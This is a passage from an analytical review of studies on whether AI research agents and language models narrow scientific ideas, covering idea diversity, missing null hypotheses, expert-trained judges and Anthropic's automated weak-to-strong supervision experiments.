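The models' ideas were also more similar to each other than to the researchers' ideas. When Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash started from the same papers, their ideas had an average cosine similarity of 0.83. The similarity to the researchers' idea was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.78 for DeepSeek. This supports convergence, but the most useful comparison would be between two research teams that started from the same six papers, and only one team wrote a paper from each set. Two teams' ideas might also have had a similarity of 0.83.

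Chen and colleagues tested two possible reasons for the narrowness. One was that titles and abstracts give models too little detail to propose anything except a general combination. To check this, they had the same two models read the full text of the earlier work for 1,000 of the papers and write their own summaries before proposing an idea. The number of ideas that connected literatures rose from 456 to 551 for Qwen and from 489 to 521 for DeepSeek.

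Another possibility was that the models needed longer to think. Qwen and DeepSeek can both work in a reasoning mode, writing out intermediate steps before answering. Turning it on raised Qwen's share of connecting ideas from 49.7 to 71.1 percent and DeepSeek's from 52.2 to 59.1 percent. The entropy of their motivations fell from 0.66 to 0.48 for Qwen and from 0.68 to 0.62 for DeepSeek. Perhaps reasoning makes a model more consistent in choosing the answer it already favoured. Two models are too few for a general rule, though, and a survey of 6,749 scientists produced a contrary result for reasoning models.

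### Published papers against first attempts

The comparison is uneven because a published idea has been through several rounds of selection. Researchers probably considered other ideas, dropped some that failed in early experiments, and then had to satisfy reviewers. Each model had one attempt, and nobody discarded the bad ideas. Researchers may also start with many plans to combine two methods and abandon most of them.

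Selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap. If researchers' first ideas included the same share of connecting ideas as the models' did, other ideas would have to be about 6.5 times as likely to survive as connecting ideas for that share to fall from 47.1 percent to 12.1 percent by publication. Starting from 64.2 percent, they would have to be about 13 times as likely. Reviewers do complain about papers that merely join two existing methods, but a penalty that large seems implausible, so selection probably explains only part of the gap.

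The instructions may explain another part of the difference. The model that summarised the published papers had to state each paper's innovation, its departure from earlier work and its key insight, which emphasises what is specific to that paper. The models that wrote new ideas had to "synthesize the research gap", which emphasises what several papers have in common. The summaries also seem to have made the researchers' ideas look better than they were. The labelling model marked 0.0 percent of those ideas as superficial combinations, and it is hard to believe that 11,683 papers include almost none.

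Chen and colleagues also tried a more neutral prompt with two of the models. Qwen's connecting ideas fell from 5,807 to 5,247, and DeepSeek's rose from 6,094 to 6,368. This rules out the word "synthesize" as the main cause of these two models' connecting ideas. But the neutral prompt still supplied a set of related papers and asked for gaps in them, and a natural response to being given six papers is to look for a way to connect them. Giving the models one paper, or none, would be a better test.

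GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine models tested, also did the labelling. Its labels show no sign of bias in its own favour, since its motivations were the second furthest from the researchers'. Two of the study's authors checked 150 of the labels and agreed with them far more often than expected by chance. However, they could see each label while judging, and people tend to accept a plausible answer they have already been shown.

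None of these objections seems strong enough to account for a gap this wide, but together they make its true size uncertain. The obvious remedy is to give researchers the same six abstracts and an afternoon, then label their first ideas along with the models'. That would also show how similar two researchers' ideas are when they start from the same papers.

### Agents told to be original

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested five systems on 155 research areas across 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. Each area was a group of papers that cite similar earlier work. In each run, a system received the titles and abstracts of five papers from one area. Unlike Chen and colleagues' models, four of the systems could also search a database, which was restricted to papers already available at the time. The fifth made a single request to a model, with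 no search.

The systems included versions of the AI Scientist and of Co-Scientist, in which several agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. All the prompts included a request for novelty, and Agent Laboratory's was for ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Combining the five systems with five language models produced 219,655 usable ideas.

Breadth, measured as the average cosine distance within a research area, was 0.554 for the agents' ideas, 7.5 percent lower than the 0.599 for the same number of human papers. The agents' ideas were narrower in all 12 fields except mathematics. GPT-5.4 had the lowest breadth of the five models, at 0.518, although Tang and Yang could afford to run it only on papers from 2022. The other four were open models small enough to run on modest equipment, so the study provides less evidence about the most capable systems.

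Using five models instead of one increased the variety of ideas only slightly, and the researchers' ideas were still more varied. The breadth of ideas from a single model ranged from 0.518 to 0.572. The average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, compared with 0.599 for human papers.

Moving away from existing work doesn't guarantee breadth. Agent Laboratory's ideas were the furthest from their starting papers, at an average distance of 0.382, compared with 0.265 for the system without search. But they were also closer to each other than any other system's ideas were, with a breadth of 0.541. The demand for something unlike anything seen before seems to have led many runs to similar ideas.

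The task may account for some of the difference in breadth. An idea that draws on all five starting papers will usually fall somewhere between them in topic, so a collection of such ideas covers a narrower range than the papers do, whether models or people write them. Tang and Yang compared the breadth of the agents' ideas with that of the starting papers. A fairer comparison would have been with later papers by researchers who were also building on those five.

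The study also measured how far the agents' ideas and later human papers moved from the five starting papers. The average distance was 0.322 for the agents' ideas and 0.410 for human papers that cited at least one of the five. The agents had all five papers as their assigned topic, but researchers often cite a paper just for a dataset or statistical method in work on a different subject. Some of the human papers therefore probably weren't attempts to extend the same research.

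### Coverage of the next year's keywords

Tang and Yang also checked whether agents anticipated where a field was going, using a model to extract keywords from every idea and paper. They defined a field's frontier as the 10 percent of keywords that appeared most often in the following year's papers, excluding the comparison papers. The agents' ideas included 28.5 percent of these keywords, and human papers that followed up on the same starting papers included 36.5 percent.

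The word "frontier" may mislead, because the measure rewards popularity. A keyword counts as frontier if it is common the next year, and many such keywords were already common this year. An agent that proposed excellent work on a neglected parasite would not score higher unless many researchers also studied that parasite. The agents' lower figure means that they missed more of the field's mainstream, not that they were too conventional.

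It isn't clear whether the missing keywords are evidence against amplification, because that depends on whether they were the most common ones or those lower on the list. A model that exaggerated the field's favourite topics should do well on the most common keywords, but it could still miss many others, because a keyword counts once, however many ideas contain it. An agent that wrote a thousand proposals on the three most popular topics would cover those three and miss all the others.

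A measure based on citations is just as hard to interpret. Tang and Yang scored each idea by how well cited the 20 most similar human papers were, with zero as the average for a paper's research area and year. The agents' ideas scored 0.387, compared with 0.492 for later human papers. Tang and Yang conclude that the agents work in lower-impact regions of science, but the agents' ideas were still close to papers with more citations than average. This may be because the ideas stayed close to the papers the agents started from. When Tang and Yang tested the method on papers with known citations, its predictions correlated only weakly with the actual citations, at about 0.16.

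Only 10.5 percent of the agents' ideas addressed a question absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4 percent introduced a new method. If an agenda is a set of questions, the agents mostly took theirs from those papers. New questions were more common in sociology and business than in engineering and the natural sciences.

However, Tang and Yang report no equivalent percentage for human papers, and most researchers also spend their careers on questions that other people posed. Deciding whether a question is new is partly a matter of judgment, and three language models gave the same answer for 74 percent of the ideas they checked.

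### Proposals from 2025 and papers from 2026

Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents propose the research that a community does next. They had agents write proposals based on the literature available at the end of 2025 in four areas of computing, then compared the proposals with papers from January to August 2026. The areas were machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (programs that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. The experiments used six language models and produced more than 90,000 proposals.

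A model first reduced each paper or proposal to five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. For every 2026 paper, the researchers found the five most similar proposals, and a second model judged whether any of them matched the paper on each part. The score for a set of proposals, averaged over the human papers *H*, is

$$M = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{h \in H} \frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i(h)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = -\log_2 p_i$$

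Here *m* is 1 if some proposal matches paper *h* on part *i* and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part. A match counts for more on parts where human papers rarely match each other. In machine-learning systems, 28 percent of papers share a problem with another 2026 paper, so the problem has a weight of 1.8. The approach has a weight of 4.6 because 4 percent of papers share one. Approach and plan together make up nearly three quarters of the total weight.

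Papers by different researchers don't often match one another either. When Zhong and colleagues scored the 2026 papers against each other, the result was between 10.5 and 13.9 percent, depending on the area. They call this the human level. The agents averaged 18 percent of that level, and no set of proposals reached half of it. On a similar score for the literature each document cites, the agents averaged 26 percent of the human level.

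Part of the gap comes from the sizes of the groups. Most sets contained 300 proposals, while the areas had between 1,136 and 5,188 papers from 2026, so each human paper had far more others it could match. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had two of the models write as many proposals as there were papers. The scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level.

Four of the six models came out in 2026 and may have seen some of the papers in training, but they matched fewer of them than the two older models did, reaching 14 percent of the human level compared with 26 percent. Llama 4 Scout had the best match but the worst ratings from reviewers, so closeness to the field is evidently not the same as quality. In Tang and Yang's study, too, an older Llama model came closest to human papers in its coverage of common keywords. Post-training may have moved newer models further from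 the balance of their training text.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents find the field's directions fairly well and fail mainly in choosing an approach. In one of their examples, a human paper and two of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals all addressed world models that must adapt to a changing environment without forgetting what they learned. The paper added small trainable components to a fixed network, and one proposal did much the same. The other proposal left the network unchanged and looked up stored observations.

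The conclusion understates how much difficulty the agents had matching the problems researchers chose. In automated research, 19.1 percent of the 2026 papers shared a problem with another 2026 paper, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals matched only 2.1 to 3.4 percent of the papers' problems. Llama 4 Scout averaged about a third of the human level on both problems and approaches. The agents did worse on approaches in some cases, but they also missed most of the researchers' problems.

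### Assigning topics and listing crowded ones

Zhong and colleagues ran every model under four conditions. In the first, an agent was given only the general area and chose freely. In the second, it was given one topic and chose its own problem within it. In the third, it was given no topic but got a list of the area's most common tasks, methods and pairings (100 of each), with each one's share of the 2025 papers. The fourth was like the second, except that agents worked in rounds and could read proposals from earlier rounds.

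The effect on breadth was large. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash in automated research. The task and method counts come from sets with as many proposals as there were 2026 papers, and the other two columns come from sets of 300. Idea diversity is 100 percent when no proposal shares any part with its nearest neighbours.

| Condition | Distinct tasks | Distinct methods | Idea diversity | Idea matching |
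|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 36 | 103 | 23.2% | 1.7% |
| Assigned topic | 125 | 191 | 55.8% | 2.1% |
| List of common directions | 39 | 114 | 22.5% | 1.9% |
| Assigned topic and earlier proposals | 192 | 220 | 73.6% | 1.8% |
| 2026 papers | 200 | 268 | 87.5% | 10.5% |

The agents worked on 36 tasks when they could choose freely, compared with 200 for the researchers. Assigning topics to the agents more than tripled the number of tasks they worked on. Showing them which directions were crowded added only three tasks and did not make their ideas more varied.

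The results of these two conditions probably differed because each agent with an assigned topic had different instructions from most of the others, while the agents with the list all had the same information and so had no reason to choose differently from one another. A single researcher who learns that a topic is crowded can look elsewhere, but 300 copies of one model that learn the same thing may all look in the same place. Agents that could read earlier proposals had some idea of what the others had done, and they covered the most tasks.

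The list might also have encouraged conformity, since it contained only common directions. Its introduction said that new work often opens directions not on the list and that agents should use it as a reference, but this advice seems to have had little effect. A list of the rarest directions would have been an interesting comparison.

The breadth from assigned topics came from the experimenters rather than the model. Zhong and colleagues gave the agents the field's own emphasis by assigning topics in proportion to their frequency in the literature, with extra weight for recent years. A topic with twice as many recent papers got about twice as many agents, and one with very few papers might get none. In Schattschneider's terms, this rule organizes a bias into the system, though a broader one than the model showed when choosing freely.

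Greater breadth also did little to raise the matching score. That would be a failure if the aim were to predict the field, but the score gives no credit for good ideas that researchers overlooked. An agent that proposed only neglected questions would score close to zero, as would one that proposed nonsense. Zhong and colleagues describe the score as a measure of agreement with what a community chose to do, and acknowledge that a low score doesn't by itself mean low quality.

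### Proposals that no paper shared

Zhong and colleagues tested whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities or weak ideas by asking 11 experienced reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. Half of the proposals matched a paper, and half of the papers matched a proposal. Each document received two reviews, with scores converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

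| Documents | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals that match a paper | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| Proposals that match no paper | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| Papers that match a proposal | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Papers that match no proposal | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |

The unmatched proposals scored lowest on all three measures, which counts against the view that models find good ideas researchers have missed. They were only about one point behind the matched proposals in overall rating, but further behind in feasibility and expected success. Reviewers seem to have thought the unmatched ideas were about as good overall but less likely to work.

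Comparing proposals with papers on expected success is unfair because reviewers saw the abstract of each document, and a finished paper's abstract often reports that its method worked, while a proposal has no results to report. This may be why proposals and papers differed more on expected success than on any other quality. The reviewers also believed that 86 percent of the proposals were AI-generated, compared with 39 percent of the papers. Hiding the source would therefore not have stopped them from scoring work lower if they thought it was AI-generated and were inclined to do so.

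Neither problem explains the difference between matched and unmatched proposals, since both groups lacked results and reviewers suspected both equally often. But each group had only 48 proposals, so the 7.6-point gap in expected success could be partly due to chance. Experts also tend to like familiar ideas, and proposals that resemble current work are more familiar. Also, an idea that will probably fail can still be worth pursuing if success would matter enough.

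The average is also a poor guide to the quality of the best ideas. One reviewer gave an unmatched proposal from Claude Haiku 4.5 an overall score of 75 and took it for a human paper, while an unmatched 2026 paper got 25 from its reviewer. A laboratory that can generate thousands of proposals cheaply needs only a few good ones, if it can recognize them.

### Which claims the results support

The three experiments bear differently on whether models reproduce a field's emphases, amplify them or converge on a pattern of their own.

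| Study | Reproduction | Amplification | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Against, for kinds of idea | Against, for connecting ideas | For |
| Tang and Yang | For questions in the supplied papers only | Possible but untested | Moderately for |
| Zhong and colleagues | Against, when agents choose freely | Possible but untested | For, within one model |

Chen and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the view that models faithfully reproduce their field. If models had copied the mixture of ideas in published papers, about 12 percent of their ideas would have set out to connect separate literatures, but half did.

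Connecting literatures is a minor motivation among researchers, slightly less common than the 14.3 percent that an even spread across the seven kinds would give, but it became the dominant one in the models' ideas. The models therefore did not amplify the field's favourites. Chen and colleagues do use the word "amplify" for this shift, but in a looser sense. "Convergence" fits better, since all nine models moved in the same direction.

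These results describe the kinds of ideas models propose, but don't show which topics they would choose. Chen and colleagues deliberately gave researchers and models the same papers, which largely fixed the topic. A model could produce too many syntheses and still give each disease or dataset the same share of attention it gets in the literature.

Another possible explanation is that the models reproduced something in their training text other than the ideas in papers. In review articles, grant applications and the introductions of ordinary papers, researchers often write that two bodies of work have developed separately and should be combined. A model trained on such text might repeat this suggestion far more often than researchers act on it. Sorting a large sample of these passages into the same seven categories could test this.

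Tang and Yang's agents repeated questions from five papers in the prompt. This shows how strongly an agent's agenda depends on what someone gives it to read, but it is weak evidence of what the agent absorbed in training. The measured narrowness could reflect amplification if the ideas cluster around an area's most popular topics, but average distances don't show where the clusters are. The similarity between different models' ideas is better evidence, and it suggests moderate convergence.

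In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, the free-choice condition is the most informative because nobody supplied a topic. If the agents had chosen tasks in the same proportions as researchers, their proposals, which were as numerous as the papers, should have covered about 200 tasks. They covered 36, which is hard to reconcile with reproduction. If those 36 were the field's most common tasks and took a larger share of the proposals than of the papers, that would be amplification. If many of them were rare among researchers, the agents would have a preference of their own. The low diversity under free choice shows that runs of the same model converge, and comparing the six models' choices would show whether different models also converge.

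Published papers connect literatures much less often than models' ideas do, so a developer who wants to correct this tendency would do better to look first at post-training and at how people ask for ideas. Training on a more balanced literature would be the natural remedy if models had picked up the tendency from their field.

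## A survey of 6,749 scientists on hypotheses written by models

In the same study as their analysis of 39 million papers, Bao and colleagues invited scientists who had recently posted preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, to rate hypotheses that models had written about the scientists' own research questions. The reviewers in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, judged proposals on other people's subjects. The survey is better evidence of which answers models overlook than of which questions they would put on an agenda, because each hypothesis answers a question somebody has already chosen.

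### Puzzles without the authors' answers

The study started with 121,640 preprints posted after 2023. Of these, 68 percent were in biology, 20 percent in medicine, 9 percent in social science and 3 percent in chemistry. The researchers left out the main preprint server for computing and mathematics, partly because its papers are common in training text. They also compared 8,000 of their preprints with a sample of one training corpus and found no real matches. This makes it less likely that the models remembered the authors' answers, although most companies keep their training text secret.

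OpenAI's o3-mini turned each paper's introduction into a short background and a puzzle, and extracted the authors' hypotheses separately. In the study's example, the background explains that some lenders make small loans to groups whose members are all liable if one defaults. The puzzle is why borrowers repay these loans more reliably than individual loans to similar people, and the authors' hypothesis is that group members watch and pressure one another. If any sentence in the background or puzzle was too similar to the authors' hypothesis, the researchers discarded the text so that the models would not be given the answer.

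Twenty-six models then wrote hypotheses from the background and puzzle alone. Nineteen answered directly, five were reasoning models, and two were "deep research" agents that also searched the web. All date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for newer models.

Each author received five of these hypotheses, with at least two from the models that answered directly and at least two from the others. The authors rated each one from 1 to 9 on how novel it was, how feasible it was, how likely it was to be true, and how likely they would be to study it for a new paper. The researchers chose hypotheses that differed as much as possible, which made them easier to rate but hid any repetition from the raters.

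About 6 percent of the 112,101 invited scientists took part, and 5,259 of the 6,749 participants supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Participants resembled the other scientists in age, output, citations and earlier use of AI, and their subjects closely matched those of the full set of papers. Their opinions of AI may still have been unusual, since the researchers didn't know what people who never replied thought of AI. Participants also knew that the hypotheses came from AI and didn't rate any from colleagues, so the ratings can't show whether scientists would have preferred ideas from people.

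### Similar answers from different models

Models that answered directly wrote the most similar hypotheses about the same puzzle. Reasoning models wrote hypotheses that differed more from each other, from the authors' hypotheses and from those of the other models.

The researchers also measured how far each group's hypotheses spread out on a map. They represented every hypothesis by its displacement from the puzzle in an embedding, then used t-SNE to compress the embedding to two or three dimensions. The reasoning models' hypotheses covered a wider area. The similarity scores are more convincing evidence than the map, because t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours together and can distort larger distances. A second mapping program gave the same result but has a similar weakness.

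Reasoning models were therefore more varied than the other models, but Bao and colleagues write that they can draw no robust conclusion about whether reasoning models were as varied as people.

They also found no evidence that models from the same company were more alike than models from different companies. They suggest that companies' training text, post-training and model designs have largely converged. A scientist who consults a second company's model may therefore get a less independent opinion than she expects.

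### The missing null hypotheses

For the loan puzzle, a null hypothesis, or claim of no effect, might be that peer pressure does not affect repayment because reliable borrowers choose each other. The authors seldom proposed null hypotheses, and every model proposed them even less often. In their abstract, Bao and colleagues make the stronger claim that no model proposes null hypotheses spontaneously.

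Models can write null hypotheses when asked. To train the program that detects them, the researchers had o3-mini write 1,000. Two people checked a sample of 100 and agreed that all of them were null. So the omission reflects what the models propose by default.

The shortage of null hypotheses is the clearest candidate so far for an omission that models inherited from the literature, because the literature has the same gap. Researchers publish studies that find an effect and leave the others in a drawer, which scientists have called the file drawer problem since at least 1979, when the psychologist Robert Rosenthal wrote about it. Connecting separate literatures, by contrast, was far more common in models' ideas than in published papers. The shortage also affected models from eight companies, as one would expect if it came from text they all share. Web search didn't remedy it either, and a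 search mostly finds the same published literature.

Inheritance alone should only reproduce the rarity of null hypotheses in the training text, so post-training may explain why models proposed them less often than the authors did. If 10 percent of the hypotheses in the training text were null, squaring the shares, as in the earlier example of raters who prefer the familiar, would leave about 1 percent. Alternatively, null hypotheses may be rarer in the training text than in these preprints, and the models might be reproducing that lower rate accurately.

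Good null hypotheses are also hard to write. The claim that the phase of the moon has no effect on loan repayment is only interesting if somebody expected an effect. A model therefore has to know what people in a field expect, and Bao and colleagues argue that papers seldom contain enough information to work this out. Much of what scientists know about dead ends is in failed experiments, rejected grant applications and abandoned notebooks, which don't become training text. The researchers add that scientists often never begin a study that might find nothing, so there isn't even an unpublished result.

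The study's instructions may also have discouraged null hypotheses. The prompt specified "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible" hypotheses, and null results are hard to publish, so a model that followed the instruction might avoid them. The puzzles may have had a similar effect. One of the example puzzles given to o3-mini as a guide was how androgen levels influence stomach disease, which presupposes that they do. The filter against leaks could also remove puzzles of the form "does A increase B?", because these often restate the authors' hypothesis. A null hypothesis would have been a natural answer to these puzzles.

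The models had no results to guide them, but the authors had usually seen their results before writing the paper. An author who found no effect could therefore present its absence as the hypothesis.

An experimenter could test the first two explanations by deleting "publishable" from the prompt and asking whether an effect exists instead of how it works. If the models' rate rose to match the authors', training would have little left to explain. If it hardly changed, the experimenter could next compare a base model with its post-trained versions, and then compare models trained with and without a large archive of negative results.

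### What scientists would choose to study

Bao and colleagues next estimated what made scientists more willing to study one hypothesis than another. They compared each rating with the same scientist's average, so that people who rated everything generously wouldn't distort the result. With the other ratings held constant, each extra point for probability was associated with 0.31 more points of willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. A hypothesis rated two points higher for novelty but one point lower for probability would therefore be slightly less attractive, gaining 0.24 points and losing 0.31.

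The survey's definitions may have contributed to this preference for safety. Under them, a probable hypothesis "should be intuitive", so a scientist could rate a surprising hypothesis as less probable even if they thought the evidence for it was good.

Scientists also preferred hypotheses like their own. With all three quality ratings held constant, an increase of 0.2 in cosine similarity to the scientist's own hypothesis was associated with an increase of about 0.26 points in willingness. The researchers call similarity the strongest influence on willingness, but its coefficient of 1.28 is for a full unit of similarity, while the coefficient for probability is for one point on a nine-point scale. An increase of 0.2 in similarity has about the same effect as an increase of 0.8 points in probability. Which influence is stronger in practice depends on how much the hypotheses varied in similarity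 and in probability.

This preference may be practical rather than prejudiced. A scientist who studies peer pressure among borrowers already has the data, training and contacts to test another hypothesis about peer pressure. But if many scientists used models and picked the suggestions closest to their own work, the field could keep its existing emphases even if the models' suggestions were broad.

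The weight on probability was higher in biology and medicine, at 0.33, than in social science, at 0.27. The researchers attribute this to the cost of failed experiments in the life sciences. Highly cited scientists didn't rate the models' hypotheses lower for quality, but they were less willing to adopt them. The estimated difference in willingness between the most and least cited was about half a point in social science and less than a tenth of a point in biology.

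Hypotheses in social science also received the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues suggest that models imitate the majority view and do badly where scholars disagree about theories and interpretations. This is plausible, but social scientists may also be stricter raters. Ratings of hypotheses written by people would have helped to separate the two explanations.

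### Judges trained on experts' ratings

A laboratory that generates thousands of hypotheses can't ask an expert about each one, so many systems use a model to judge them. The researchers gave three models the same instructions the scientists had received. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality, so they accounted for at most about 12 percent of the variation. The models gave nearly every hypothesis a score slightly above the middle of the scale.

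The researchers also tested whether automated judges could pick which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher. The best existing reward model, a program that scores text according to people's preferences, was right 49 to 55 percent of the time, depending on the quality being rated. A language model that scored each hypothesis separately sometimes did worse than guessing, apparently because it often gave both hypotheses the same score.

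Language models did better when the researchers asked them directly to choose the better hypothesis. The best model then agreed with the scientists in 59 to 61 percent of cases, though its answers could change with the order of the hypotheses or the wording of the question. So part of the poor result came from the scoring method, not an inability to tell the hypotheses apart.

To do better, Bao and colleagues trained a model called Qwen3-14B on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. For each quality, the model gives a hypothesis *y* a reward *r*(*y*). If the scientist preferred *a* to *b* by *m* points, the penalty during training is

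$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b) - \lambda m\big)$$

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much the size of the scientist's preference matters. The penalty is small when *a*'s reward is well above *b*'s. If λ is 1 and the scientist scored *a* at 8 and *b* at 5, *a*'s reward must exceed *b*'s by more than 3 to bring the penalty below that of an even guess.

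In biology, the trained model agreed with scientists in 69 percent of pairs for novelty, 62 percent for feasibility and 67 percent for probability. The researchers compare this with peer review, where two reviewers agreed on which of two conference papers was better 61 percent of the time. The comparison illustrates that no judge could reach 100 percent, but the tasks differ. The conference reviewers judged whole papers, many of them in computer science, while the model predicted one scientist's ratings, and its prompt included that scientist's own hypotheses.

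If a developer used such a model to filter hypotheses or reward a generator, it could pass on experts' preferences along with their knowledge. The survey gives a rough idea of which hypotheses this would favor. Hypotheses that were 0.2 more similar to the author's own scored about 0.68 points higher for probability, 0.46 higher for feasibility and 0.63 lower for novelty. If the developer added the three scores, the more similar hypothesis would gain about half a point. Novelty would need about 1.8 times the weight of each other score to cancel this advantage. This estimate assumes that the trained model copies the scientists' ratings faithfully, which it does only in part.

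The prompt would determine whose preferences the generator learned. If it contained one scientist's hypotheses, the rewards would probably favour her line of research. If every laboratory put a field's best-known hypotheses in the prompt, their generators would all move towards the same few ideas.

The trained model may also rate null hypotheses inaccurately, because it learned from ratings of model-written hypotheses, which were almost never null. A system that relied on it could keep null hypotheses off the agenda even though no scientist had rejected them. Bao and colleagues have released the trained model, so anyone could test this by scoring pairs of hypotheses that differ only in whether they claim or deny an effect.

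### Does reasoning broaden or narrow ideas?

Chen, Zhao and Cohan found that reasoning made two models more likely to propose the kind of idea they already proposed most often, whereas in this survey reasoning models produced more varied hypotheses than other models did. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differed. Chen and colleagues gave a model several related papers and let it decide what was missing, while Bao and colleagues supplied the puzzle and asked only for answers. Longer reasoning might make a model choose the same kind of gap repeatedly but help it find an unusual answer once someone else has chosen the gap. Chen and colleagues' task is closer to drawing up a research agenda.

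The two studies also measured variety differently. Chen and colleagues counted kinds of ideas across thousands of papers, while the survey's researchers compared the meanings of different models' hypotheses about a single paper. If every model answered every puzzle by combining two theories, Chen and colleagues would find almost no variety, but the survey's researchers could still find plenty if each model combined different theories.

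The two studies differ most in their choice of models. Chen and colleagues turned reasoning on and off in the same two models, so little else could explain the change. Bao and colleagues compared five reasoning models, four of them made by OpenAI, with a separate group that included many small models from other companies. The researchers say that size alone doesn't account for the greater variety, but differences in training might. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek R1, one fairly close pair on their list, would reduce the problem.

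Chen and colleagues therefore have better evidence about the effect of reasoning itself, though only for two models. Bisht and colleagues found similarity between different companies' frontier models, and it was as strong in models that anyone can download as in proprietary ones. That similarity also gives little reason to expect that reasoning solves the problem of convergence. Many frontier models can now reason before answering, but only a comparison with reasoning turned off would show whether it helped or hurt. Running the same models in both modes on both tasks, and applying both measures to the results, would resolve most of the disagreement.

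### Can low ratings show that an idea is weak?

In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, reviewers expected less success from proposals that matched no recent paper. Researchers may have had good reason to leave those ideas alone, or the reviewers may have preferred familiar ideas regardless of merit. The survey suggests that such a preference could have a large effect, since a hypothesis 0.3 less similar to the author's own would be expected to score about one point lower for probability.

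But the low ratings may be right. The scientists surveyed had already investigated the puzzle, and many had found evidence for their own hypothesis. If peer pressure does explain why borrowers repay group loans, a similar hypothesis is more likely to be true than an unrelated one, and an accurate rater should score it higher. The scientists also gave unfamiliar hypotheses more credit for novelty, so they didn't dismiss them altogether.

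The ratings can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows which of the hypotheses are true. Suppose experts give 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar hypotheses the same low score for probability, and experiments confirm 20 of the familiar ones. If about 20 of the unfamiliar ones are also confirmed, the experts judged both kinds fairly, but if 40 are, they underrated the unfamiliar ones. Researchers could test this without running their own experiments by collecting ratings of hypotheses that other teams are already testing, before the results are known.

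Having several experts rate each hypothesis would also help. In the survey, normally only one author rated each one, so a low score could mean that nearly every expert would reject the idea or only that this author disliked it. If four specialists reject an idea and a fifth is eager to test it, that idea is a better candidate for a neglected opportunity than one that all five find mediocre.

Even accurate ratings of this kind would not identify neglected questions. Every puzzle in the survey came from a paper, so at least one team had already thought it worth studying. To test whether experts can recognise a neglected question, researchers would have to show them a mix of questions from published papers and questions from outside the literature, such as requests from patients' groups. The experts would also need to rate how much an answer would matter, because a question isn't true or false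 and can be important even if every hypothesis about it seems unlikely.

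## Reports from automated alignment research

In two projects reported by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, people chose the problems and how to score the results, much as the scientists in the survey had chosen their puzzles before any model was involved. The agents did much more of the work than the models in the survey, proposing methods, running experiments and revising their ideas for days. These are only two cases, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its models can do research, so neither report shows what agents usually do.

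### A weak teacher and a strong student

In the first project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision. In this setup, a small "teacher" model labels training examples, many of them wrongly, and a larger "student" model has to learn from those labels without copying the mistakes. Alignment researchers study this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In the project's main task, the models had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better.

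The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR. If the teacher's accuracy is *W*, the student's accuracy after training on correct labels is *C*, and its accuracy with the method under test is *S*, then

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{S - W}{C - W}$$

A method has a PGR of 0 if the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 if the student does as well as it would when trained on correct labels. If the teacher were right 60 percent of the time and training on correct labels would bring the student to 80 percent, a PGR of 0.23 would mean an accuracy of 64.6 percent, and 0.97 would mean 79.4 percent.

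Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which could also invent their own methods, reached 0.97 after five more days. Their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. The agents' methods didn't always work elsewhere. The best one scored 0.94 on a mathematics task but only 0.47 on a coding task, and when the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

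### Nine starting points or one

Each of the nine successful agents started with a different, deliberately vague direction from a person. One direction was to use interpretability tools, and another was to reweight the training data. A third, which Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 454*, was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with "unsupervised elicitation", which means drawing out what a model already knows without using labels. A second team of nine agents had no separate directions.

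To compare the teams, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, such as data filtering, distillation and self-training (in which a model learns from its own answers). They calculated the entropy of the families each team was using at each point in the run. For nine agents, the entropy is 0 bits if they all use the same family and about 3.2 bits if they all use different ones. If six agents use self-training and the other three each use a different family, it is about 1.4 bits.

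The agents with separate directions stayed spread out across methods. Those without them concentrated on a few families of methods, including self-training, and Wen and colleagues write that they "collapse quickly". According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team without separate directions still achieved almost triple the baseline set by two human researchers, which puts its PGR a little below 0.69. It therefore left about a third of the gap unrecovered, compared with 3 percent for the team with separate directions.

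The agents that converged on self-training were copies of one model. They shared their findings on a forum, so some may have copied each other. But the agents with separate directions also used a forum, so sharing can't fully explain the convergence. It is also unclear whether the agents' preference for self-training came from the literature. Sorting published papers on weak-to-strong supervision into the same eleven families would show whether researchers favour it too.

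There was only one team of each kind, so luck may account for part of the difference in scores. The separate directions also both made the agents differ and gave them hints from people who knew the field. In a preliminary trial, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the pool again leaned heavily towards self-training. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew without removing it. Claude evidently didn't supply the variety by itself. Similarly, the agents that Zhong and colleagues tested covered far more tasks when somebody assigned them topics.

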